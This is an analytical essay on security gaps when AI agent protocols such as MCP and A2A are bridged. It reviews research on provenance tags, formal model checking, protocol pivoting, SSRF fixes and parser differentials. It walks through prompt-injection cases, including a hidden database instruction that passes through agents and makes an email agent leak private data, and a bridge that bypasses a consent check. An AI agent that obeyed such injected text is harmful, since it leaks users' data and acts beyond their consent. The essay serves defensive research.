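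A system that tracks individual values must also decide where each value came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes first looking for an exact match in the user's input or a tool's output. If a value would give the agent authority to act and its source is ambiguous, the system treats it as untrusted. For other unclear values, the system uses a language model to classify the source and applies a cautious label if confidence is low. The system therefore still relies on the model's guesses, but not for the most sensitive decisions.

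The record can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker hides an instruction in a database. A database agent and a coordinating agent both treat the instruction as untrusted data, so it cannot change their plans. The coordinating agent then includes the text in a request to an email agent, whose planning model reads the request directly. The hidden instruction changes the email agent's plan, causing it to send private information to the attacker. To prevent this, the source tags would have to stay attached to the text in the request, and the email agent would have to keep text tagged as untrusted away from its planning model.

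## What goes wrong when two agent protocols are joined?

In the example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a hidden instruction took effect because its label disappeared when one agent passed the text to another. A bridge, which translates messages from one agent protocol into another, can lose information in the same way. Maria's assistant needs a bridge whenever the result of an MCP tool has to be turned into an A2A task for Northlight's agent. The bridge may be a separate gateway or a few lines of code in the assistant.

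MCP and A2A are built on different assumptions about trust. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes MCP servers as tool providers under the host's control, and A2A agents as autonomous peers that hide their internal state.

### What a bridge has to carry across

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to book one night in Bergen for a conference, at no more than 200 euros:

1. The assistant calls an MCP tool that fetches the conference's web page.
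2. The tool returns the page, which advises visitors to stay at Northlight for the whole week.
3. The assistant's model mixes up the advice and the request, and the bridge sends Northlight's agent the A2A task "Book a room for the whole week".
4. Northlight's agent calls an MCP tool of its own to make the reservation.

Nobody has attacked anything, and every message is well formed. But five kinds of fact can go missing in step 3:

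| | What the assistant's side knew | What Northlight's agent may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Maria wanted one night, and a web page suggested a week | A request for a week |
| Sender | Maria and the web page are different sources | One text, labelled `ROLE_USER` |
| Permissions | One night, up to 200 euros | A token that does not mention either limit |
| Consent | Maria agreed to one night | No record of what she agreed to |
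| Audit record | The week came from a particular tool call | A new task with no link to that call |

It is easy to lose track of the sender because A2A labels everything from the calling side `ROLE_USER`, so the web page's advice arrives with the same label as Maria's own words.

Permissions are hard to carry from one protocol to the other. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, MCP's authorization ties an access token to one client, one user's consent and a set of permissions on a single MCP server. The bridge therefore needs a new credential for Northlight, and someone has to write Maria's limits into it again. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, points out that OAuth authenticates only the last hop and keeps no record of the authorizations that led to it. The limits must also still apply in step 4. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the main task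 for a company using both protocols as ensuring that whatever restricts the A2A delegation also restricts the second agent's MCP call.

Some designers want bridges to translate through a common format. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) describes a gateway that converts each message into a neutral form with fields for the task's meaning, context and security policy, then rebuilds it in the target protocol and validates the result. Five protocols would need five mappings instead of ten pairwise ones. But the gateway can only copy what the original message contains, so if the assistant never wrote down that Maria agreed to a single night, the field for that fact stays empty.

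A2A lets developers add their own fields through extensions. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), there are four official examples, including one for tracing requests, and none covers governance.

### How AgentRFC turns a specification into a model

*AgentRFC*, which Zheng and Zhang published in March 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to find out what joined protocols guarantee. It examines MCP, A2A and three less common protocols: ACP-Client, which connects code editors to coding agents; ACP-Cap, a general agent protocol that has begun to add consent checks; and ANP. Zheng and Zhang expand ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", but Anbiaee and colleagues use the same initials for the Agent Network Protocol.

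Their method works in five steps:

1. They collect a protocol's documents and rank them, with the text of the rules above schemas, diagrams and code. Where the documents conflict, they record an ambiguity.
2. They extract every clause that affects behaviour or trust, and note whether it is a "MUST", a "SHOULD" or a "MAY", or whether the specification is silent. MCP yielded 37 clauses from eight documents.
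3. They rewrite each clause as a structured record of who acts, what triggers the action and what changes. Each action belongs to the protocol, to the environment (such as a token expiring) or to an attacker.
4. They convert the records into TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to the next.
5. A program called TLC explores every state that the model can reach and checks whether a given condition always holds.

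If the condition fails, TLC produces a counterexample, the shortest series of steps from the starting state to a state that violates it. Zheng and Zhang check each condition in a separate run because TLC stops at the first failure.

One of their eleven principles limits delegation. In slightly simplified notation, for any two different agents a and b:

delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]

The right-hand side is the set of permissions that agent a started with, and the left-hand side is what a has handed to b. A counterexample could look like this:

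1. Maria's assistant starts with permission to book and to pay. The hotel agent may only book, and a third agent may do neither.
2. The assistant gives the hotel agent permission to pay.
3. The hotel agent passes that permission to the third agent.

The condition fails at step 3 because the hotel agent did not start with permission to pay. Read literally, the condition is stricter than the usual rule that delegation may only narrow authority. The hotel agent passed on exactly what it had received, and the assistant may have wanted it to. A2A has no rule about the scope of a delegation, so the model can't distinguish wanted from unwanted re-delegation.

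Zheng and Zhang then turn counterexamples from their modelling into tests of real software, and report 42 such tests on reference SDKs and official reference servers.

### Broken rules and missing protections

Checking five protocols against eleven principles produced 33 violations at the level of the specifications. It would be wrong to read this as 33 broken rules. Zheng and Zhang divide the conditions they check into four categories:

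| Source of the requirement | Example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The specification has a "MUST" | MCP servers must sanitize tool output | Software breaks the protocol's own rule |
| The specification has a "SHOULD" | MCP servers should make tokens expire | Software ignores advice |
| The authors' list of security principles | A2A agents should not widen a delegation | The protocol lacks a protection the authors want |
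| The authors' model of a complete protocol | ANP should define its message format fully | A whole area is vague |

The distinction affects what a developer should do with a finding. Zheng and Zhang would report the first kind as a failure to comply and the third as a request for a new feature. They do not publish how many of the 33 findings fall into each category, which makes the total hard to interpret. The total also can't be read simply as 33 out of 55, because the paper mentions only seven checked principles for ACP-Cap, of which four failed.

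Even the clearest example is open to argument. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP's reference SDK does not sanitize tool output, which they count as non-compliance. But the sanitization rule applies to servers, and a developer can add sanitizing code to a server built with that SDK. It is also unclear what would satisfy the rule when the output is ordinary prose, since no filter reliably separates instructions from information.

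A counterexample may also come from the model of the protocol rather than the protocol itself. Zheng and Zhang separately label failures caused by their own unsupported assumptions and those caused by ambiguous documents. ANP, which exists only as a white paper, has the largest share of the latter.

### Twenty failures out of 21

Zheng and Zhang's main claim concerns what they call composition safety, meaning that a security property that holds for each protocol alone should still hold when a bridge joins them. They cite a precedent from cryptography, Cortier and Delaune's 2009 work showing that protocols can be secure separately but insecure together.

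To test it, they built five models in which two systems share a bridge. Each model records whether a weakness on one side has affected the bridge, whether the bridge has passed on credentials, and whether its actions appear in anyone's audit log.

| What the model joins | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A tool protocol and a delegation protocol | Text injected into a tool's output widens a delegation |
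| One tool server behind another | Injected text and credentials pass through, and the client trusts a server it cannot see |
| A tool protocol and a capability protocol | An operation avoids a consent check by taking the other route |
| A delegation protocol and a capability protocol | The two disagree about who has authority and when credentials end |
| Two separate groups of delegating agents | Limits on delegation break at the boundary |

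Of the 21 safety conditions across the five models, 20 failed. The exception, a condition about isolation between the two groups of agents, held because of how the model was built. All five conditions failed for one tool server behind another, which Zheng and Zhang consider the most widely deployed arrangement. They describe the bypassed consent check as a confused deputy. In Maria's case, the assistant might have to ask her before paying through one protocol, but a bridge could send the same payment through another that doesn't require her consent.

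This result is good evidence that the specifications contain no rules for bridges, but much weaker evidence about the bridges companies actually run. The specifications require no protections for a bridge, so a model built from them includes none, and a model checker can easily find a path to failure. A real bridge might still check Maria's limits.

Some of the conditions are also very demanding. One requires that a weakness in one protocol not correlate with any change of state in the other. This would be hard for almost any useful bridge to meet, because a bridge exists to let events on one side cause changes on the other. Zheng and Zhang stress that studying each protocol alone could not have revealed any of the 20 failures. This is almost true by definition, since the conditions are about the bridge and a model of a single protocol doesn't include one.

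The paper's introduction refers to violations "across all protocol pairs", but five protocols make ten pairs, and only three of the paper's five models join different protocols. The models are also small, with two or three agents and two permissions. A counterexample in a small model is still valid, but a condition that holds there may fail in a larger system. People interpreted the specifications by hand, so any mistakes they made would carry through to the results.

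The paper withholds the full counterexamples for the joined protocols, and the tests meant to confirm them, until the affected developers have had time to respond. Outsiders therefore can't yet check the 20 failures step by step.

The specifications have also changed. *AgentRFC* cites the November 2024 version of MCP, though it takes account of the OAuth rules added in March 2025. One of the paper's principles requires credentials to end when a session closes, but the July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions.

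*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026), a larger analysis of the same kind, followed in June with eight joined models and 80 tests on real software. It reproduced nine of ten behavioural findings about MCP and A2A in both the models and the software. For the tenth, MCP could fail to refuse a request safely in the model, but in practice the HTTP layer underneath compensated. Only nine of the 80 tests covered protocols in combination, and the findings for pairs that have no bridge in production still rest on models alone.

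### Translating through an older agent language

A second study from March 2026, Mahipal's *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems*, examined what is preserved in translation between protocols. It covered MCP, A2A and FIPA-ACL, an agent language standardized in 2002. Every FIPA-ACL message declares what kind of act it is, such as informing, requesting or proposing. It can also name the vocabulary it uses, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) notes that this was only a label, and agents with different vocabularies had no way to reconcile them. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), MCP and A2A gave up most of the formal meaning in exchange for a simple fit with ordinary web technology.

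Three protocols allow six one-way translations. Mahipal treats each as a functor, a mathematical map that carries one structure into another, and asks which security properties survive the trip. The study sorts the possible faults into six categories and uses three programs to check formal statements about them:

| Program | Statements checked |
|---|---|
| ProVerif | 44 |
| Tamarin | 36 |
| TLA+ | 7 |
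| Total | 87 |

Of these, 77 held and 10 failed. The central failure occurs when a request starts in MCP with an OAuth credential, becomes a FIPA-ACL message and then returns to MCP. FIPA-ACL has no cryptographic authentication, so the credential is gone when the request comes back. Mahipal calls this a cross-protocol replay vulnerability and argues that gateway engineering cannot restore what the translation destroyed.

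That is true of a gateway that stores no state, but one that stored the user's identity before translating could look it up when the message returned. MCP bans token passthrough, so the gateway needs a new token anyway. To get one, it has to determine which user the request belongs to, and the round trip puts that link between request and user at risk.

Mahipal's abstract describes proofs, a list of 80 attack vectors and a classifier for detecting attacks, but no test on a working bridge. The classifier's score was modest (a macro-F1 of 0.72, where 1 is perfect), and Mahipal warns that it depends heavily on the training data. A companion paper, *Protocol Translation Vulnerabilities in LLM Agent Communication Stacks* (Mahipal, 2026), reports a detection rate of 96.3%. But its classifiers were trained on CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, two general collections of network traffic that are older than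 MCP and A2A, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they would detect attacks on agent bridges.

It is also uncertain how many systems the round trip affects. Mahipal counts FIPA-ACL among three protocols that dominate current deployments, but Yuan and colleagues describe it as hard to scale and cumbersome to connect to web services.

The failure rates in these studies can't be compared because each depends on which conditions the researchers chose to check. *AgentRFC* found that 20 of 21 conditions failed, Mahipal found that 10 of 87 did, and in the companion paper all 16 held.

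### Is "protocol pivoting" a new kind of attack?

In May 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, claimed to have identified a new class of attack. In *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), an attacker enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and reaches something that only another protocol can do. The preprint has three scenarios:

- An attacker who gets in through MCP gains wider privileges over A2A, because the second agent trusts the first.
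- A malicious agent impersonates another over A2A and uses that position to add capabilities on the MCP side.
- Injected text arrives through one protocol and influences an agent's behaviour in another.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June proposal to the IETF, describes one attack chain in more detail. In this chain, an injected instruction first makes an agent call an MCP tool against an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and negotiates with an outside service under that agent's identity. The proposal leaves the pattern "for further analysis". It was an individual submission without IETF endorsement, due to expire on 3 December 2026.

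The idea attracted wide attention in October, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had repaired the same type of fault after hearing from Mohiuddin. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

The fault is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly, such as a company's internal systems. The MCP servers accepted a web address or path from an agent without checking where it really led. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, and only one checked the address against an approved list.

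Checking the address once may not be enough. Syed explains that a host name can point to a harmless public address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. The server then verifies one destination and uses another, much as a SAML site could verify one assertion and read a different one. The server can prevent this by checking the address when it connects and again after every redirect.

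Google's public record of the flaw, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Mohiuddin with the discovery and rates the severity 8.0 out of 10. The record classes the flaw as ordinary request forgery and mentions neither A2A nor pivoting. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 31 July. Version 1.5.0 fixed the flaw, according to *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026).

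Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, and regards the five fixes as confirmation. They do support the prediction. JPMorgan, for example, introduced the fault itself, because the Amazon project from which it adapted its server never fetched addresses supplied by a caller. But all five fixes concern how an MCP server handles web addresses, so they show that the first stage of a pivot is common without providing an example of an attacker continuing into a second protocol.

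The argument for treating these failures as a distinct class is that defenders can miss them. Antipov describes an instruction that passes through several agents while each component does its normal job. The receiving agent gets the request from an agent it trusts and may check it less strictly than text from outside. One team could test its MCP servers and another its A2A agents, and both could find nothing wrong. *AgentRFC* reached a similar conclusion two months before Mohiuddin's preprint, using a model in which injected MCP output widened an A2A delegation.

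That earlier date also counts against the claim of novelty, as does *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026). That post, from 4 March, describes how attackers can use prompt injection and an agent's delegated authority to move between isolated systems without stealing credentials. Every stage of pivoting already has a name and a known defence. Google's record mentions a malicious prompt as one way to trigger its flaw, which fits the view that pivoting is prompt injection combined with familiar web faults.

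The sceptics have the better argument, because the attack doesn't need two protocols. In *AgentRFC*, all five conditions also failed in the model that joined one tool server to another of the same kind. The attack on Google's ADK repository moved from a public agent to a privileged one through GitHub comments, with no bridge between MCP and A2A. In both cases, a component accepted an instruction because of who delivered it, without checking who had written it. "Protocol pivoting" is still a useful name for one route such an instruction can take, and a reminder to test the whole route.

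Mohiuddin's proposal is less reliable on what the protocols already require. Syed writes that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements, but its authorization rules have required servers to check a token's audience since June 2025. Under the proposal, servers would also refuse tool calls until the opening handshake is complete, but MCP removed that handshake eight weeks later.

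## Can disagreement between components be designed out?

Developers fixed most of the faults described so far one at a time, after someone found them. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a research programme that tries to prevent such faults through the design of message formats. It treats the valid inputs to a program as a language with a grammar.

Sassaman and colleagues argue that designers should define the language of valid messages precisely and keep it as simple as the task allows. A program should then check that a whole message belongs to the language before it acts on any part of it. Many programs instead have hand-written checks scattered through their code, so a later step may rely on something that no earlier step checked. A simpler language also limits the damage from a bug. If a format can carry scripts that its users don't need, an attacker who exploits a bug in the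 parser may be able to run them.

### What no general procedure can decide

Sassaman and colleagues also require components that exchange messages to have equivalent parsers. How hard this is to check depends on the grammar.

A grammar is a set of rules for building valid strings. In a context-free grammar, each rule states what one symbol may become, whatever surrounds it, which is enough to describe nested brackets. No program can take any two context-free grammars and always determine whether they produce the same strings. The standard proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it eventually stops:

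1. Take any program and imagine a complete record of it running until it stops, with one snapshot per step.
2. Write a context-free grammar that produces every string except a correct record of this kind. This is possible because every incorrect record has a fault somewhere, and a context-free grammar can describe strings with at least one fault.
3. Write a second grammar that produces every string.
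4. The two grammars produce the same strings only if the program never stops. A procedure that could compare any two grammars would therefore solve Turing's problem too.

This rules out a procedure that decides equivalence for every pair of grammars, but a particular pair may still have a proof of equivalence. Testing every string in order of length will eventually find a difference if there is one, but failing to find one never proves that the grammars are equivalent.

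Simpler grammars avoid the problem. A grammar is deterministic if a parser can read its input from left to right, keeping track of open brackets, without having to guess. Géraud Sénizergues proved that a procedure can decide whether any two deterministic grammars describe the same language. Some unambiguous context-free grammars are not deterministic, contrary to what Sassaman and colleagues state. Palindromes, for example, have an unambiguous grammar, but a parser reading from left to right has to guess where the middle is.

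More is possible for regular languages, which have no unlimited nesting. *Certified Splitting* (2026) gives a procedure for comparing two sets of rules that split text into words and symbols. It either proves that both sets always split text in the same places or produces an input on which they differ.

Parsers can disagree even when their grammars match. Two JSON parsers can accept exactly the same texts, yet if an object repeats a name with the values Oslo and Bergen, one parser may read Oslo and the other Bergen. JSON's grammar, though deterministic, doesn't specify what a repeated name means. No deterministic grammar can forbid repeated names of unlimited length either, so a parser needs a separate check to reject them. Length fields, as in HTTP, also go beyond context-free grammars, and Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that most network protocols have features of this kind. LangSec's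 simplest formats are therefore more a goal for new designs than a description of existing ones.

### Certificates with two readings

In *PKI Layer Cake* (2009), Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson found parser differentials in the certificates that identify websites. To get a certificate, a site's owner sends a certificate authority a request containing several name fields. The authority can verify only the common name, which holds the site's address. A browser later compares that field with the address the user is visiting.

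Software disagreed about what to do with several common names:

| Software | Common name it used |
|---|---|
| OpenSSL, a widely used library | The first |
| Internet Explorer | Every one |
| Firefox | The last |

An attacker could list his own site first and a bank's site later. An authority that relied on OpenSSL would check only the attacker's site before issuing a genuinely signed certificate, and the browsers would accept that certificate for the bank.

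Two other disagreements had the same effect. Both browsers stopped reading a name at a null character, which marks the end of text in some programming languages. An authority might read the whole name and therefore check a different domain. Internet Explorer also misread some unusually encoded field numbers, so it treated a field as a common name when the authority did not recognize that field. Authorities had to ignore unknown fields because they could not verify most of the name.

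Kaminsky and colleagues concluded that the makers of cryptographic libraries had to fix all three problems, and that browser makers and certificate authorities might have to act too. A simpler grammar could have prevented the misread field numbers, but all the software would still have needed to follow an explicit rule for which of several common names counts.

### The dispute over Postel's advice

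Jon Postel, who edited the early internet standards, advised programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others". *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains why this made sense. Early specifications were imperfect, and a usable protocol was worth far more than a perfect document. Software that tolerated other programs' mistakes let the network grow while engineers worked out the details.

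Tolerating mistakes caused problems later, because senders had no reason to fix a mistake that receivers accepted, and every new program had to accept it too. For example, some widely used servers dropped an encrypted connection if the client's first message ended with an empty extension, even though the standard allowed one there. Client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid this bug. Sassaman and colleagues object to tolerance on security grounds, because each tolerant program guesses the sender's meaning in its own way and parsers no longer behave consistently.

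Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which programs report an error instead of guessing. Developers of faulty software then notice the problem quickly. This works only if many programs are strict and the specification clearly supports them.

Strictness can also cut off users who have done nothing wrong. Thomson and Schinazi accept that some old clients will stop working, and advise measuring how many before making a change. They warn that excluding too many could split a protocol into incompatible versions, which may be worse than the original disagreement. Their advice doesn't apply where nobody can update the software. The board that published their document gave it "broad but not unanimous" approval. The published text is milder than an early draft, which was named "postel-was-wrong", according to the document history.

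One way to resolve the dispute is to standardize how programs tolerate errors, since tolerance is much safer when every program handles the same errors in the same way. This happened with BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes. Its standard once required a router to reset the connection after a malformed update, but many routers responded less disruptively, such as by dropping only the affected route. A later standard turned this practice into exact rules for each kind of error.

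MCP and A2A are young enough that enforcing their specifications strictly is still relatively easy. Thomson and Schinazi argue that developers of a protocol's early software have a stronger duty to follow the specification, because later developers copy whatever that software accepts.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared parser | The same parsed data, if versions and settings match | Components may use the data differently | Components must upgrade together, and one bug affects them all |
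| Canonical form | The same data always produces the same bytes | A program may verify the canonical text but read the original | Every program must convert data identically |
| Signing exact bytes and passing on only verified content | Nobody can forge that content without breaking the signature or stealing the key | Two receivers may interpret the bytes differently | Intermediaries cannot reformat the signed part |
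| Rejecting ambiguous input | Agreement on accepted messages, if the rules cover every ambiguity | Ambiguities that nobody has noticed | Some old clients stop working |

Dejector, a 2005 tool that Sassaman and colleagues describe, illustrates the first remedy. It blocks database queries that an attacker has altered. A developer supplies a list of approved queries, and Dejector builds a checker using only the rules from the PostgreSQL database's grammar that those queries need. Because the checker and the database share a grammar, an attacker can't easily write a query that they parse differently. Several competing tools used a different version of SQL, the query language, with no proof that it matched the database's version. But Dejector is tied to one revision of PostgreSQL's parser, so a database upgrade may require a new checker.

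*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines the best-known canonical form for JSON. It is an informational document, not a formal internet standard. According to pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization*, the scheme puts names in a fixed order, writes values as JavaScript does and permits only a restricted form of JSON. That form forbids repeated names, so the Oslo–Bergen object has no canonical version. However, a program that first loads the object with a lenient parser may lose one of the cities before it can detect the repetition.

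Rundgren and colleagues allow data to be sent in its original form while the sender and receiver both compute the signature from the canonical version. This is convenient, but unless the receiver reads its data from the canonical text, it recreates the risk that SAML sites faced.

Signing the exact bytes removes the conversion step, but the receiver must still use only the data it verified. That requirement was also the main lesson of the ruby-saml fix.

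*Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves that if an HTTP message has only a length, only a standard chunk marker or neither, every parser that fits its model agrees on where the body ends. A front server that rejects all other messages would therefore remove disagreement about the body's end as a source of request smuggling. But the proof assumes that every parser recognises the standard marker, and many real attacks used malformed headers, so the server must also reject messages with malformed headers. MCP's rule for mismatched headers also uses rejection, in this case for copied fields.

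A company that controls both components can combine these remedies. The first component rejects ambiguous input and, as in the Oslo–Bergen example, forwards a new message containing only the data it accepted. This is harder between companies, because rewriting a message invalidates the original sender's signature, so the receiver would have to trust the company that rewrote it.

### Finding the disagreements that remain

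Differential testing gives several programs the same input and compares the results. It doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it misses any mistake that all the programs share. A conformance suite compares each program with an expected answer, so it can catch shared mistakes if its developers thought of the case and got the answer right. Even the official MCP suite once contained a client that omitted required headers.

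AI has made differential testing much faster. Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *CornerCase*, used GPT-5 to read the specifications of five internet protocols one section at a time. The model copied out each sentence that restricts valid input, then wrote tests just inside and just outside each limit. The researchers ran the tests on 38 implementations, and the model rated how likely each disagreement was to be a real bug:

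| Stage | Total for the five protocols |
|---|---|
| Rules extracted | 645 |
| Tests written | 2,026 |
| Tests on which implementations disagreed | 1,059 |
| Disagreements rated likely to matter | 218 |
| Remaining after grouping similar cases | 144 |
| Bugs reported to developers | 42 |
| Bugs acknowledged | 26 |
| Bugs fixed | 18 |

Some of the bugs affected identity. Several web servers returned pages when the Host header, which names the intended site, was missing or malformed. Tests from the full step-by-step method revealed 297 disagreements, compared with 13 when GPT-5 received the whole web-address specification at once.

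Singha and colleagues report that people now spend more effort checking results than producing them. They discarded many disagreements because the specification allowed more than one behaviour. That is reasonable in a search for bugs, but two permitted behaviours can still be dangerous if the program that checks a message follows one and the program that acts on it follows the other. Some of the discarded cases could therefore be useful to someone looking for parser differentials.

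*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) used language models to propose places where a specification left behaviour open, then tested them on two open-source implementations of mobile-network software. It confirmed 60 differences across six protocols. In 32 cases the programs took conflicting actions, such as accepting and rejecting the same message, and in 12 they sent inconsistent notifications. In the other 16 they ended up in different internal states, which only a later operation revealed, so a test that compares only the immediate replies would miss them.

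Older methods still work well on a narrow target. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) generates random valid files in pickle, a Python format often used to store AI models, and compares Python's three ways of reading them. The abstract published by LangSec (2026), the field's annual workshop, reports 14 new discrepancies. Four could let a malicious file get past security scanners like those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The tool doesn't test malformed files, and Applegate and Kellas note that it can't prove no discrepancies remain.

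Formal verification can provide that proof for a suitable format. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) defines a language with a deterministic grammar for messages between agents. Its 176 computer-checked theorems include a proof that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar permits, so two parsers verified this way for the same grammar could not disagree about which messages are valid. However, the proof doesn't cover the faster parser meant for everyday use, which is separate, hand-written code that O'Connor compares with the verified parser through ordinary differential tests.

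Verification is only as good as the specification behind it. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg described using language models to write specifications for existing software, but warned of a circular dependence, because a specification derived from faulty code may simply describe the fault. Performance is another obstacle. In an abstract in the LangSec programme, Brady and Smith acknowledge that checking input at every function boundary slows programs enough to deter developers. They propose repeating a check only where the program has changed the data.

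### When the receiver reads ordinary language

Free text has no grammar that separates instructions from information. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, compares the problem to dictating the manual for a dictation program. The speaker has to say phrases such as "delete last word", which the program should write down instead of executing.

O'Connor argues that determining whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harm means solving undecidable problems. This can be true when the message leads an agent to run arbitrary code. For many everyday messages, though, the more basic obstacle is that nobody has defined the correct reading of every sentence, so a checker has nothing to compare the model's reading with.

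Exact-byte signing remains the most useful of the four remedies. It can still show that Northlight's agent sent this text and that nobody changed it, but it can't control how the model interprets the text. Sharing a parser helps much less, because even a single model can interpret the same text differently from run to run.

Converting text to a canonical form can remove differences in characters, but not differences in how the text is interpreted. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono cite an attack that hid instructions in configuration files using characters invisible to people. Removing such characters would make the person and the model see the same text, but they could still understand "a hotel near the airport" differently. Software can also reject a booking request with no date, but it can't list every ambiguous sentence.

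Developers can still limit what the model's reading of a text can cause. In one design, the model reads the text and fills in a typed message, whose fields accept only certain kinds of value. For a hotel booking, the fields might be a city from a list, a number of nights and a maximum price. Ordinary software checks the message before the system acts on it.

Some frameworks prompt the model for the right format and then try to repair its answer, an approach von Hippel and Miyazono consider too weak. A stricter method blocks any output that would break the grammar as the model generates it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) tested whether software of this kind followed a grammar as defined. The software accepted all 90 valid strings and rejected all 772 invalid ones. The tested parts of the grammar used only two constructs, which made thorough testing practical.

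A correctly typed message can still be wrong. In the Bergen example, the mistaken request for a week would pass, because seven is a valid number of nights. The software can catch the error only if it compares the message with something the model did not write, such as a form in which Maria confirmed one night. Provenance tracking can help by showing whether the seven came from Maria or the web page. Von Hippel and Miyazono also suggest enforcing rules about actions, such as a rule that a database tool never deletes data. Where such rules are too hard to enforce, they suggest running tools on a temporary copy.

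### What typed messages give up

CBCL shows how much a strict format can express. It has eight basic message types, such as telling and asking, and agents can teach each other new ones. Before accepting a new type, the receiver checks that the definition does not refer to itself, stays within fixed size and time limits, and leaves the basic types unchanged. These checks take a few millionths of a second.

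The restrictions exclude some ordinary business tasks. A CBCL definition cannot add up the items on an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, so developers must write separate code for both. Different companies may write that code differently, so their applications may still disagree. O'Connor does not measure how often agents would need such code or how much the restrictions would reduce their usefulness.

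O'Connor also claims that the format addresses a root cause of prompt injection because its parser never mistakes data for instructions or instructions for data. The parser does keep them separate, but a CBCL message can contain a sentence in quotation marks, and a language model that reads the sentence may still follow it as an instruction. O'Connor acknowledges elsewhere that the language guarantees valid syntax, not shared understanding.

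Most useful agents will need some free text. Maria may want to tell the hotel that she will arrive late and would like a quiet room, and no designer can provide a field for every such request. A notes field can hold these requests, but it lets unchecked text back in.

The damage from a misread note depends on what the notes can change. If the dates, price and payee come only from typed fields that ordinary software has checked, the guest may just end up in a noisy room. But the typed fields offer little protection if the hotel agent's model can also change the booking based on the notes.
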